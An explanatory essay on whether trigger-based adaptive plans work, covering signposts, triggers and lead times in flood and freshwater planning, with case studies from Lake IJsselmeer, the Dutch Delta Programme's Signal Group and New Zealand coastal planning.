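# Do trigger-based plans work? Evidence on monitoring signposts and acting on triggers

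## How signposts and triggers are meant to work

An adaptive plan combines actions taken now with later actions that depend on how conditions develop. Planners use such plans when a decision has to last for decades and nobody can say which of several futures will occur, as with sea-level rise, the standard example. They take the urgent actions first rather than building everything for one forecast. They then monitor chosen indicators, called signposts, to learn whether the plan and its assumptions still hold. The plan also specifies triggers in advance, which are the signpost values that call for a decision or an action.

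A simpler arrangement is periodic review, in which planners reassess the plan at fixed dates, whatever the signposts show. A plan can also combine reviews with triggers. The argument for adding triggers is that conditions can change partway through a six-year review cycle, and a reviewer with no agreed threshold can always find a reason to wait for the next review.

### Watching the assumptions under a plan

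Much of the vocabulary comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a method that RAND, an American research institute, had developed for the US Army. The army's long-range planners had been extrapolating trends up to thirty years ahead, but when the Cold War ended, no extrapolation looked reliable.

The method starts with an existing plan. Planners list its assumptions and pick out those that a plausible event could overturn within the planning period. For each of these, they define signposts. They also look for shaping actions, which are meant to make the assumption hold (or fail, if that would suit them better), and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for its failure. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates these terms with dinner on a restaurant patio. Phoning ahead for a table is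 a shaping action. Asking a neighbour about borrowing a car, in case one's own breaks down, is a hedging action. A forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner is a signpost.

Dewar and colleagues at RAND wanted a signpost to indicate clearly that an assumption was becoming more or less vulnerable, but they conceded that such clarity is hard to get. The army assumed, for example, that it would go on playing a primary role in keeping global stability. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict instead, that would count against the assumption, but the RAND team thought that even seven such interventions in a row would leave room for doubt.

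One of their examples comes from Peter Schwartz's book on strategic planning. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of the market. Shell's planners worked out what a political opening in Moscow would look like and who might lead it, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as chief economic adviser.

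This is impressive foresight but thin evidence that signposts lead to action. Schwartz gave no details of how Shell responded once the sign appeared, and Dewar and colleagues could only presume that the company followed its prepared responses. The steps they could name, such as an extra effort to cut the platform's cost, were hedges that Shell took because the scenario was plausible, without waiting for any sign of it.

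### Preparing the next move

Assumption-Based Planning protects one plan. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, working on Dutch water management, wanted planners to have several routes ready. Their 2013 paper, *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combines signposts and triggers with adaptation pathways, which are alternative sequences of actions with points at which planners can switch between them.

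The method assumes that an action meets its objective only until conditions change too much. A dike of a given height, for example, works only up to a certain sea level. The point at which an action no longer meets its objective is called its adaptation tipping point. Planners can state this point as a condition, such as a certain number of centimetres of sea-level rise, and then use scenarios to estimate when that condition might occur. The estimate can be rough, and Haasnoot and colleagues accepted one such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

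The resulting plan is drawn like a metro map, with actions as lines, tipping points as terminals, and transfer stations where planners can switch to another action. In the illustration, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D would last the full century in every scenario. Action B would last about five years before another change was needed. Action C would last the century in all but one scenario. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each route.

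The map does not show when to start work on the next action. Most actions take years to prepare, so planners who wait until the sell-by date will have nothing ready to switch to.

### The timing rule

In this example, the town and all the numbers are invented. A tidal barrier protects a port town, and the council's objective is to keep the chance of a flood below 1 in 1,000 in any year. Engineers calculate that the barrier can do this until the sea is 60 centimetres above its level in 2020, when the council adopted its plan. That 60-centimetre rise is the barrier's adaptation tipping point.

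The signpost is the mean sea level at the harbour gauge. The trigger is a lower value, not yet chosen, at which the council must decide on a new barrier. A finding that the sea has reached that value is a signal, as would be a finding that the signpost shows a relevant trend.

A new barrier has a lead time, the time it takes to study, approve, fund and carry out the next action. Here it is 25 years. Counting back from the tipping point by the lead time gives the decision node, the latest moment at which the council can start the next action and still have it ready. A signal is useful only if it comes before that node, a requirement that Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, build into their design for a monitoring system. So:

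decision node = tipping date − lead time

Suppose the barrier fails in 2050 in a fast future and in 2080 in a slow one, which puts the node at 2025 or 2055. A signal in 2040 is 15 years late in the fast future and 15 years early in the slow one. If the council starts building at once, the new barrier opens in 2065. By then the town has spent 15 years below its own safety standard in the fast future, while in the slow one it has paid for a barrier 15 years before it needed one.

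The council could try to avoid both outcomes by choosing its trigger well, but the right choice depends on a speed it does not know. Let the sea rise steadily, by 2 centimetres a year in the fast future and 1 in the slow. During the 25 years of lead time it rises by 50 centimetres or by 25, and the trigger has to leave room for that rise:

trigger = tipping value − (yearly rise × lead time)

This gives 10 centimetres for the fast future and 35 for the slow one. Each value goes wrong in the other future.

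| Trigger | Fast future (node 2025) | Slow future (node 2055) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | Signal in 2025, no time to spare | Signal in 2030, 25 years early |
| 35 cm | Signal in mid-2037, over 12 years late | Signal in 2055, no time to spare |

A 10-centimetre trigger is the cautious choice, but it can lead to false alarms as well as early spending. A false alarm is a signal given when no relevant change is under way, and the lower the trigger, the more easily a run of high years at the gauge can cause one by chance. Chance can also hide a real rise, resulting in a missed alarm, where a relevant change gives no signal.

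Shortening the lead time helps more than designing a better trigger. If the council cut the lead time to 10 years by finishing its studies, reserving the land and settling the permits in advance, the nodes would move to 2040 and 2070. The 2040 signal that came 15 years too late would then come just in time. This is why pathway plans include cheap preparatory steps to keep later options open.

The RAND team had already reasoned this way in 1993. If an assumption might fail in 2000 and the response would take five years, they wrote, the army's financial plans should include the money for 1995. They counted back from the earliest plausible failure, not the average one. By their test, an organisation can wait if it expects a warning that will leave enough time to act, or if it expects no warning but could respond quickly enough after the failure. Otherwise it should consider acting now, and if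 the last safe date arrives without a signal, it should act without one.

By that test, the port town should not have waited for its gauge after 2025, because the earliest plausible failure was 25 years away and the new barrier would take just as long to complete. If the lead time is long enough, a trigger is unsuitable however well the monitoring works.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Most organisations that monitor their plans check whether they carried out an action as intended and whether it worked. In the port town, this would mean inspecting the barrier, counting its closures and recording any floods. Organisations with an adaptive plan also have to look ahead and establish whether the next action is due. Haasnoot and colleagues call the first kind of monitoring retrospective and the second anticipatory.

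The two can use the same gauge and still give opposite impressions. In the fast future, the old barrier performs perfectly in 2025, 2030 and 2045, so every backward-looking report is favourable. But the last safe date to start replacing it was in 2025.

### Four links in a chain

A trigger can protect the port town only if four conditions are met. The council and the people it answers to must agree on a trigger value, the change must be distinguishable from noise in the gauge record, it must become so before the decision node, and someone must commit the money. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, all four would be met about 40% of the time.

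Fixing one problem with a trigger can make another worse. Lowering the trigger gives planners more time to act but causes more false alarms, and a council that has had two false alarms may be slower to act on the third signal. Requiring stronger statistical evidence makes people trust the signal more, but they receive it later.

Researchers can test the first link by checking in written plans and negotiation records whether the parties agreed on a number or only on general wording. Haasnoot and colleagues observed in 2013 that policymakers sometimes choose to keep their targets vague. Without a measurable objective, planners cannot define a tipping point or count back from it to set a trigger.

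Detection is the easiest link to test without waiting for the future. Analysts can generate artificial records, build a trend into some of them, and count how often a signpost gives a false alarm or misses a real trend. Detection depends heavily on the choice of signpost. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year, and the records are so short, that climate change is very hard to see in them. Land use, population and sea level change more gradually and are easier to follow.

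Comparing the detection dates from such experiments with realistic lead times tests whether detection comes in time. The durations of similar completed projects are probably a better guide to lead times than the schedule in the plan.

Researchers can test the last link, from trigger to action, only by finding plans in which a signpost reached its trigger and tracing what people did next. Even a good case can be interpreted in more than one way. A council that orders a new barrier a year after the signal may be reacting to last winter's flood rather than to the signal. Twenty years without a signal may mean that little has changed, or that the monitoring missed the change.

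Histories of this kind are scarce, largely because not enough time has passed. The port town adopted its plan in 2020, and even in the fast future its barrier does not reach the tipping point until 2050. Real pathway plans are also young. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) examined 238 papers in depth for *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* and described the approach as still moving from theory to practice. Monitoring has had less attention than drawing the maps. Few studies had looked at it when Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues published *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (2017), which also pointed out how hard it is to keep a monitoring system going while goals and values change. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025) draws lessons from a decade of practice in New Zealand,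 yet it opens by acknowledging that concrete action ahead of climate impacts remains "elusive".

The developers of both methods were frank about this. In 2013, Haasnoot and colleagues tested theirs on a simplified version of a real Dutch problem, which they called a virtual world, using expert judgement and earlier model results instead of a purpose-built model. Dewar admitted that it is difficult to count the surprises a planning method has prevented, and offered anecdotes instead. In one, from late 2000, RAND's approach revealed that a manufacturer's plans assumed a boom would continue. The market turned before the firm had fully considered a downturn. Dewar concluded that the firm was at least not entirely surprised, but the case could equally be an example of a warning that came too late.

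More decades of experience will not by themselves show whether trigger-based plans work. Dewar and colleagues argued that following a single plan over time cannot prove that its method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel, so they settled for asking whether planners found the method useful. For triggers, the natural competitor would be the same plan with periodic review but no triggers, and no government runs two flood plans side by side for the same delta.

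## Lake IJsselmeer: agreeing on trigger values

The people responsible for a plan have to agree on a trigger value before anyone can compare a signpost with it. Hermans and colleagues studied how hard this is at Lake IJsselmeer in the Netherlands. Together with the neighbouring Markermeer, it is the largest freshwater reservoir in western Europe. Water managers control the lake's level tightly to balance flood protection, freshwater supply, nature, recreation and shipping.

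The freshwater plan for the lake is part of the Delta Programme, through which the Dutch government prepares for climate change and socio-economic developments. For now, the plan provides a 20-centimetre freshwater buffer and lets managers vary the lake level more over the year. Local users are to reduce their demand and help limit salt intrusion. These measures would be enough until 2100 in some scenarios, but in others planners would have to add to them within a few decades. They could then raise the buffer to 40–50 centimetres, create more local storage or ask users to accept shortages. When river flows are low, they could also send more water down the IJssel towards the lake and less down the Waal, which would affect the supply to the west of the country.

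### How the researchers went about it

To test a procedure for designing the monitoring of such a plan, Hermans and colleagues studied documents and observed two workshops in January and February 2014, where invited experts reviewed the draft freshwater strategies. Early that year they also interviewed six key informants in depth, from the national water authority Rijkswaterstaat, the Delta Programme, two regional water authorities, a nature organisation and an organisation of agricultural businesses. They shared their findings with the interviewees in writing. In July and October 2015 they discussed the procedure and the first results at two more workshops, with 10 to 12 government representatives.

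The researchers start from the current policy and set out its actions, the changes these should produce in the water system, the objectives, and the outside factors that could interfere. They then look for critical assumptions, which are those that matter most to success and are least certain. They take this idea partly from RAND's Assumption-Based Planning. They include the assumptions of every party whose cooperation the plan needs, since a farmers' organisation, for example, may care about outcomes that the official objectives leave out.

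Next, they give each critical assumption a signpost and a trigger, along with the values they expect on the way to the trigger. They also ask who would make future decisions, carry them out and feel their effects, and what information these people would need. Lastly, they work out who should monitor for whom. The bodies that collect the data are often not the ones that use them, so the researchers look for an arrangement in which each party gets something back for its effort.

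### Many assumptions, few numbers

The interviewees easily named many assumptions. These covered the weather, how the lake works, and whether people would see the policy as fair, which depended partly on how carefully other parts of the country managed their own fresh water.

Trigger values were much harder to obtain. The researchers ended up with a table of only ten signposts, including these seven:

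| Signpost | Trigger value mentioned | Who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply to the region | Supply "frequently" falls short of intake requirements | Regional water authority |
| The lake's 20 cm buffer | "Often" not available | Regional water authority |
| Agricultural water demand | 2% increase in evapotranspiration expected | Regional water authority |
| Average winter lake level | Target of 0.25 m below the Dutch reference level | Rijkswaterstaat |
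| Species covered by nature policy | No decline | Nature organisation |
| Sluice management | "Some room" for flexibility, such as a few extra minutes around openings | Nature organisation |
| Progress on freshwater service levels | First policy cycle complete within three years | Delta Programme |

Words like "frequently" and "often" postpone the choice of a trigger value. If supply falls short in three summers out of ten, a farmer may call this frequent and a ministry may not, although both accepted the same sentence. The phrase "intake requirements" also needs a definition. Hermans and colleagues point out that the parties would first have to agree on the region's legitimate requirements. Otherwise, farmers who switched to crops that need more water could cause the shortfall, with no change in the climate or the lake.

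Some of the entries that contain a number are not really triggers either. The 2 percent increase in evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants lose to the air) is a forecast, and nobody specified how large a departure from it would call for a new decision. The nature organisation's "no decline" is precise, but its representative added that anyone who notices a decline is "already too late". By that account, the value is the tipping point itself and leaves no time to act before it is reached.

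None of the interviewees gave intermediate values that would show a decision was approaching. The council in the port town would have the same problem if it knew that its barrier fails at 60 centimetres but had not chosen a lower level at which to start work on a new one. Some of the same researchers had found this problem in an earlier study of water-quality monitoring, so it is probably not unique to the lake.

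### Technical and political signposts

Hermans and colleagues concluded that trigger values were missing for two different reasons, depending on the signpost.

Technical signposts track outside conditions, such as rainfall and river flow, and test whether the water system works as the planners assumed. The interviewees could name these factors but found it "nearly impossible" to translate them into measurable signposts with trigger values. That work takes specialists who know the models behind the plan. Even the starting point can be unclear. *Monitoring en Evaluatie ten behoeve van Leren voor Adaptief Deltamanagement* (Hermans, Naber and Ruijgh-van der Ploeg, 2016), a Dutch-language report on the same project, notes that a policy also rests on an assumption about which rainfall patterns are normal today, before any further climate change.

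Political signposts track whether the parties are carrying out the agreed actions and achieving their objectives. Interviewees thought of these more easily, each from their own organisation's point of view. But a trigger for such a signpost is the amount of delay, damage or loss that somebody will accept, which a hydrologist cannot calculate. Hermans and colleagues interpret their table as showing that the only specific values were ones politicians had already agreed, such as the 20-centimetre buffer, and ones the farming and nature organisations proposed to advance their causes.

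In practice the two kinds overlap. The Delta Programme treats agricultural production as an outside factor, but the farmers' organisation treats it as the objective. Most technical triggers also depend on a political choice. The port town's engineers could calculate a tipping point only because the council had first decided what chance of a flood it would tolerate. More research on technical signposts alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

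Officials have reasons to avoid naming a number. A vague target leaves them room to manoeuvre with constituents and other organisations, whereas anyone can hold them to a published number. Interviewees also reported little sense of urgency, and an official gains little from a painful negotiation over shortages that may be decades away. The Dutch report adds that admitting failure is politically risky, even though organisations need to learn from it. It also gives a more defensible reason for vagueness: nobody knows what a later generation will want from the lake or tolerate.

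The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that numbers were missing. The researchers wrote only that officials "may not wish" to fix trigger values. An interviewee may give no number to protect room for manoeuvre, or because they don't know the answer or lack the authority to give one.

### What a number would leave open

If the parties had agreed on a trigger, they would still have had to decide what to do next. Many had options in mind outside the official pathways. One was to return to a stable, tightly controlled lake level, which would undo the current policy. Another was to raise the dikes, which would cost more than relying on pumps but be less vulnerable. The power to decide is also divided. The national government would decide whether to enlarge the buffer or divide river water differently, while regional and local users would decide whether to accept shortages.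 A signal at the lake would probably lead to a negotiation, and planners would have to include the time this takes in the lead time.

Hermans and colleagues also collected warnings from research on other plans. People often do not carry out plans as written, and planners who watch only their chosen signposts will miss much of what happens instead. One water company required central approval for equipment replacements above a certain cost. This threshold changed the behaviour that managers wanted to control, because engineers ordered the parts separately to avoid needing approval. Their workaround made replacement easier and the system more reliable, but also more expensive.

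Fixed indicators can also lead to "designed blindness", in which people overlook important effects because no indicator covers them. If the same reporting continues for years, it can become a routine that staff complete with unreliable data. But changing the indicators often breaks up the long records needed to see a trend and makes the people who supply the data cynical. Designers of monitoring programmes also tend to underestimate the cost, especially for local governments, which have to supply the most detail. At the lake, too, important effects would need local monitoring, and the researchers highlighted the connection between national and local bodies as needing attention.

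The lake study is small, covering one region and six interviews held while the strategies were still in draft. After months of negotiation, an organisation might accept trigger values that did not come to mind in an interview, so the study may overstate how hard agreement is. The researchers were also testing their own procedure and hardly tried the step of deciding who monitors for whom, so their overall conclusion that it is workable deserves some caution. Their finding about triggers is more credible because it was inconvenient for them.

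### Has it become easier?

The published literature gives little sign of people agreeing on trigger values. In their 2024 review of 238 papers, Haasnoot and colleagues found 18 that identified indicators to monitor and 13, about 5 percent, that also set trigger values. Those 13 typically used the values to generate pathways in a computer model, which does not require anyone to agree on them. The 5 percent figure probably understates what happens in practice, because many papers had no reason to discuss monitoring. The reviewers also name London, New York and the Netherlands as places that do monitor for signals. The review is not fully independent of the lake study, because Haasnoot and Kwakkel worked on both.

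The reviewers' explanation resembles the one from Lake IJsselmeer. Planners struggle to set thresholds because institutions make no provision for them, or because people disagree about goals, such as how much risk is acceptable, or cannot state them precisely. The reviewers suggest choosing triggers together with the people affected, or testing how much the choice of pathway depends on whose values are used. Planners can also decide the order of their measures first and leave the thresholds ambiguous.

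The Dutch have largely done the last of these. According to *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation*, London's pathway map has critical water levels along its axis, while the Dutch maps have years. A year is easier to agree on because it doesn't commit anyone to an acceptable level of shortage. But the year the lake's buffer becomes too small depends on the climate and on water demand. A plan organised by years therefore has to rely mainly on periodic review, which the Delta Programme schedules every six years.

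This vagueness has benefits. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, which draws on British and Dutch experience, reports that pathways effectively inform and mobilise decision-makers. The Delta Programme brings municipalities, provinces, water boards, businesses and the national government together in regional programmes, and some might have refused to take part if they had first had to agree on every threshold. But they may end up arguing about the thresholds when a shortage is already close. Vague plans can also fail in court. American law allows agencies to write adaptive water plans, but Haasnoot and colleagues cite research showing that courts have rejected such plans for not specifying how the agencies would meet their legal duties.

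### New Zealand's triggers and its missing money

New Zealand's planners have put more work into defining triggers. The Deep South Challenge's *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021) is practice guidance solely on this subject and draws partly on the lake study. Traverse Environmental's *Adaptation Thresholds Development Report*, written for the Hawke's Bay coast, distinguishes an early-warning point, a trigger and a threshold at which performance begins to fail. This scheme allows for the intermediate values that were missing at the lake. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation*, a review of New Zealand's first decade with the method, reports progress in designing monitoring systems, signals and triggers.

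Even so, few of the country's many pathway projects had reached implementation by the time of a ten-year symposium in March 2023. Lawrence (2023), in *A Decade of Dynamic Adaptive Decision-making tools in Aotearoa New Zealand*, attributes this to governance and funding barriers. According to the Climate Change Commission's *Local Government and Institutional Arrangements*, councils lack resources and a clear legal mandate, and worry about being sued. Tombs, Lawrence and Bell (2026), in *Perpetuating Disasters*, describe the "perpetual inertia" of a system that reacts to disasters with measures such as seawalls, which are not enough on their own.

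Much of this inertia comes from ordinary planning and funding rules. Haasnoot and colleagues observe that most planning instruments are static, which makes it hard to include decisions that depend on future conditions. Decision-makers hesitate to create uncertainty for developers, developers press for quick returns, and political cycles are short. In one of the projects they reviewed, participants came to understand the uncertainty about sea-level rise better, then used it to justify a fixed solution. They saw legal obstacles to an adaptive plan and did not want to prescribe actions that might be hard to enforce later.

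Funding rules can also make it sensible not to wait for a trigger. On New Zealand's Hutt River, planners could have spread the flood measures over time. Residents instead asked for the most far-reaching option soon, including moving people away to make room for the river. They wanted to act while the money was available, because it might not be later. They also thought acting early was fairer to the people affected, who would otherwise have faced years of uncertainty.

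Two remedies have some evidence behind them. Serious games, in which officials and residents practise making decisions under changing conditions, have helped to introduce pathway planning in New Zealand. This is evidence that people adopted the method, but not that they later acted on a trigger. Long-term funding bears more directly on action, and Haasnoot and colleagues call it critical to overcoming inertia during implementation. Their main example is the Delta Programme, which has long-term funding and a legal basis. Neither remedy supplied the trigger values missing at Lake IJsselmeer.

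## The Dutch Signal Group: detecting change in time

Planners who know what to watch still have to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation early enough to act. In the Netherlands, this is the task of the Signal Group, which looks out for developments that might require a change in the Delta Programme. *Koers houden in de delta* (2016), an evaluation by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, had recommended setting up such a group. The group started with ten experts on climate, water and socio-economic trends from several research institutes. The programme can change its strategies in any year on the group's advice, although it prefers to wait for the six-yearly review.

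Haasnoot and colleagues described the Group's monitoring system in 2018, when it was still new. They wrote as insiders, since one of them was on the staff of the Delta Commissioner, the official in charge of the programme.

### What makes a good signpost

The design has five steps. Planners first list the main decisions in the plan, its tipping points and its critical assumptions. One assumption is that the Rhine can never bring more than 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the country, because at higher flows it would flood upstream in Germany. Next, they work out which developments, including changes in the economy, technology and public preferences, could bring a decision forward or make an assumption false. They then choose signposts for these developments, check whether each could give a timely and reliable signal, and select a combination to monitor.

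Haasnoot and colleagues judge signposts by five criteria. A signpost must be measurable, timely and reliable, with few false or missed alarms. It must also be convincing to the people who would act on it, which depends partly on whether they trust the source and whether the signal fits what they already see happening. Lastly, it must be connected to institutions, so that the signal reaches a body with the power to decide, in a form that suits how that body makes decisions.

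### Early signals and convincing ones

A signpost that meets all five criteria is hard to find. Signposts close to the cause of a change usually give the earliest signal. Global mean sea level, for example, has less noise relative to its trend than sea level along the Dutch coast. Flood damage is at the other end of the causal chain and depends on many other things. If a town builds more houses behind its dike, damage can increase without any change in the river.

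Damage is more persuasive, though, because the policy exists to prevent it. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018) observe in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise* that decision-makers tend to act after extreme events, when losses are obvious and affected communities demand a response. But extreme events occur at random, so they can prompt action too soon or too late.

The Dutch planners therefore chose a mixture of signposts. Some lie in the middle of the chain, such as how often the storm surge barriers close. Alarms for closing a barrier are more frequent than closures, so counting them as well should reveal a change sooner. For the rivers, the planners suggested combining records from ten rivers in north-western Europe and using the average summer flow as a proxy for the extremes.

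A stand-in is useful only while it changes together with the quantity it represents. Low summer flows can serve as a signpost for winter floods on the Rhine because the climate scenario combines drier summers with higher winter peaks. If the real climate brought one without the other, the signpost would be misleading.

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, express this trade-off as a product:

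informativeness = relevance × observability

Relevance is how closely a signpost follows the uncertainty that matters to the plan. Observability is how well planners can estimate the signpost from the data. To test these criteria, the researchers invented a flood plan for Niamey, the capital of Niger, and ran it on real records of the Niger River from 1985 to 2013. The city's levees could hold 2,000 cubic metres a second. The plan was to raise them if flows above that level became more frequent than once in 25 years.

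They compared the average of each year's highest flow over the past 15 years with the single highest flow of the past 25. The average was less noisy, but it could miss a change that made only the extreme years more extreme. The average began to rise in 1997 and passed the highest of its possible trigger values in 2012. The 25-year maximum stayed below all its trigger values until 2010 and passed them convincingly in 2012.

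Raso and colleagues treat the average as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation, but they concede that the combination gave no clear-cut signal. Waiting for confirmation is also risky, because a 25-year maximum can rise only when the river peaks higher than at any other time in that period. The city would therefore get confirmation from the kind of flood it wanted to prevent.

### When would the signals come?

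Haasnoot and colleagues report a test on artificial records for the Netherlands, some simulating today's climate and others a scenario with 4 °C of warming by 2100. The analysts used a Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which ranks values from two sets together and checks whether those from one set tend to rank higher. They repeated the test over time to get a series of p-values. A p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the climate had not changed, and the analysts counted a value of 5 percent or less as a signal.

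In half of the simulated series, the rainfall deficit (the amount by which evaporation exceeds rainfall) gave a signal between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow took about ten years longer. Haasnoot and colleagues say large flood defence works can take 20 to 30 years to carry out, and the last column of the table adds this lead time to the signal dates.

| Signpost | Signal under 4 °C of warming | Next action ready after 20–30 years |
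|---|---|---|
| Sea level | On average between 2018 and 2035 | 2038–2065 |
| Rainfall deficit | About 2025–2035 | 2045–2065 |
| Average summer river flow | About 2035–2045 | 2055–2075 |

If the existing works reached their tipping point in 2050, the timing rule would put the decision node between 2020 and 2030. A signal from the rainfall deficit could come anywhere from 5 years before the node to 15 years after it, and a signal from summer river flow would come 5 to 25 years after it. The same signals could be early enough for quicker measures, such as enlarging a freshwater inlet.

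Because the records were simulated, the test shows when a trend is detectable but not whether anyone would act on it. It also used a single scenario with strong warming. A slower change would take longer to detect, although its tipping points would come later too.

The Delta Programme decided that an observed trend, or a change in how often something happens, was enough for a signal, so it set no trigger values for its signposts. This avoids the disagreements over numbers at Lake IJsselmeer, but it leaves open how much change is too much. Even a trivial trend can be statistically significant in a long record with little variation, and a dangerous trend may not reach significance if the record is noisy.

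### What a 5 percent signal means

Haasnoot and colleagues interpret a p-value of 5 percent as a 95 percent probability that the record contains a real change, which is a common mistake. A p-value is calculated by assuming that nothing has changed, so it cannot by itself give the probability that something has. That probability also depends on how likely a change was beforehand and how often the test detects a change when there is one.

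Imagine 1,000 rivers, of which 300 are really changing. These numbers are assumptions, as is a test that detects half of the real changes and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the unchanged rivers. It would then give 150 correct signals and 35 false ones:

probability of a real change after a signal = 150 / (150 + 35) ≈ 81%

With this test, planners could be 95 percent sure of a change after a signal only if they had already thought it about 66 percent likely. A river without a signal would still have an 18 percent chance of changing, because the test would miss 150 of the changing rivers and correctly give no signal for 665 of the others.

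Watching more signposts also raises the chance of a false alarm. If planners test ten independent signposts at the 5 percent level and nothing is changing, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Repeating the tests every year increases that chance further.

Haasnoot and colleagues recommend monitoring several signposts because they can confirm one another. This works only if planners wait for signposts to agree before raising the alarm, rather than raising it on any single one. The signposts also have to provide separate evidence, because closely related ones give a false sense of confirmation, as Raso and colleagues point out in their Niger study.

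The 5 percent level is only a convention. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a signal strong below 5 percent, moderate between 5 and 15 percent, and weak up to 25 percent. A weak signal might justify a study or other preparations, because a false alarm would do little harm. Planners would normally want stronger evidence before committing to an expensive dike, unless waiting was more dangerous than building too early.

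### Weighing false alarms against missed ones

Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, applied this reasoning to the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometre dam that separates Lake IJsselmeer from the Wadden Sea. The legal standard is a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure a year. In their example, planners decide around 2050 whether to change the renovated dam. They would raise it if the chance of failure had grown to 1 in 5,000. If the chance had fallen to 1 in 12,000, they could remove part of the outer dike and make more room for nature. For each possible trigger value, the researchers calculated the chances of acting needlessly and of failing to act when necessary.

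The rate of sea-level rise over ten years, measured at a nearby gauge, was an excellent signpost for faster sea-level rise but almost useless for detecting stronger storm surges, which also threaten the dam. A signpost close to the cause therefore helps only if planners have identified the right cause. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, could detect either change. The expected cost of errors was lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on which change had occurred.

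The same gauge could not reliably detect that the risk had fallen to 1 in 12,000, which is only slightly safer than the legal standard. Adding four neighbouring gauges helped considerably, but some risk of error remained. The calculation probably overstates the improvement, because it treated the five records as independent, although neighbouring gauges will often record the same storm.

Stephens and colleagues tried to get earlier warning of severe coastal floods by counting smaller ones. They combined records from six New Zealand tide gauges with projections of sea-level rise under three emission scenarios. As the tipping point they chose five floods in ten years at a height that the sea now has a 1 percent chance of reaching in any year. They set a trigger and an early warning at lower heights, which the sea reaches more often:

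| Stage | Height reached five times in ten years | Median start of the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Now an 18% chance a year | 2030 |
| Trigger | Now a 5% chance a year | 2043 |
| Tipping point | Now a 1% chance a year | 2054 |

The gap between the trigger and the tipping point is 11 years, but in practice it could be much shorter. Each date is the start of a ten-year count, so a council might not record the fifth flood at the trigger height until 2053. A council that needed 20 years to relocate a neighbourhood would have to start by 2034, possibly before the count for the early warning was complete. Stephens and colleagues estimated an 80 percent probability that the early warning would come before the tipping point, but only a 50 percent probability that the trigger would.

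A more cautious trigger could come decades too early, and the researchers found it difficult to choose one that avoided this but would still almost certainly come before the tipping point. They suggest adding social and economic signposts, such as insurers withdrawing cover. These might better show what a community can cope with, but people would have to agree on trigger values for them too.

Triggers from one coast also don't transfer easily to another. At Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, tides account for most of the variation in high water, so a small rise in the sea makes formerly rare levels common. Early warnings under the New Zealand definition were already occurring at both places in 2018. The same definition would give much later signals at Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, where storm surges dominate. The study assumed that storms would not change, which the Afsluitdijk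 researchers warned against taking for granted.

As the RAND team had argued in 1993, some decisions cannot wait for a signal. Haasnoot and colleagues accept this for flood defences with long lead times, where acting late would have serious consequences. Planners could also act on a weak signal if projections support it. Raso and colleagues similarly conclude from the Afsluitdijk that if no trigger value keeps both kinds of error acceptably rare, planners should improve the monitoring or choose measures that do not depend on it.

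### The sea-level warning and what followed

Some of the people consulted about the Dutch system doubted that it added anything. They argued that the Delta Programme already used scenarios and had a system for monitoring, evaluating and updating its plans every six years. The Signal Group's best-known warning provides some evidence on whether they were right.

In 2017 the Group warned that the sea might rise faster than the programme's scenarios assumed, although no gauge had reached a trigger value. The warning relied heavily on new high-end projections for 2100, and it cast doubt on an assumption behind the plan, much as a RAND signpost would. By 2018 the warning had led to further research but no change to the plan or its timing. The research institute Deltares explored the possible consequences that year, according to the Delta Programme's *Research programme on sea level rise* (2020),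 and a larger research programme followed.

For *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg*, Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk (2022) asked people inside and outside the Delta Programme how much the Group had contributed. The ministry had strongly doubted whether a weak signal about the years after 2050 justified studying changes to existing decisions, but it eventually joined the Delta Commissioner in starting the research programme. Some interviewees credited the Group, while others said the research was already being prepared and the Group was one influence among many.

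The evaluation also found that the Group had never systematically monitored the eight indicators announced in 2018, so its statistical design has hardly been tested in practice. Six of the 15 interviewees seriously doubted the Group's value in its current form, although all 15 thought someone should look out for signals. Two-thirds of the 152 survey respondents did not know the Group, but only about 4 percent of those invited responded, so the true proportion could be quite different.

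The Deltacommissaris (2024) decided to keep the Group small and separate from the six-yearly review. The Group would not maintain its own dashboard of indicators, and it issued no advice for 2023. Petersen, who had led the evaluation, became its chair.

The research programme ended in 2026, after six years. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 19 June, concludes that the present approach to flood protection could technically cope with at least 3 metres of sea-level rise, given enough space, sand, clay, money and workers. Sea-level rise does not require a decision this century to abandon the current strategy of storm surge barriers that open and close. The Maeslant and Eastern Scheldt barriers will need replacing between 2070 and 2100 because of their age, not sea-level rise. If replacement takes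 20 to 30 years, work would have to start between 2040 and 2080, so the lack of a new barrier in 2026 is not evidence that the Netherlands ignored the warning.

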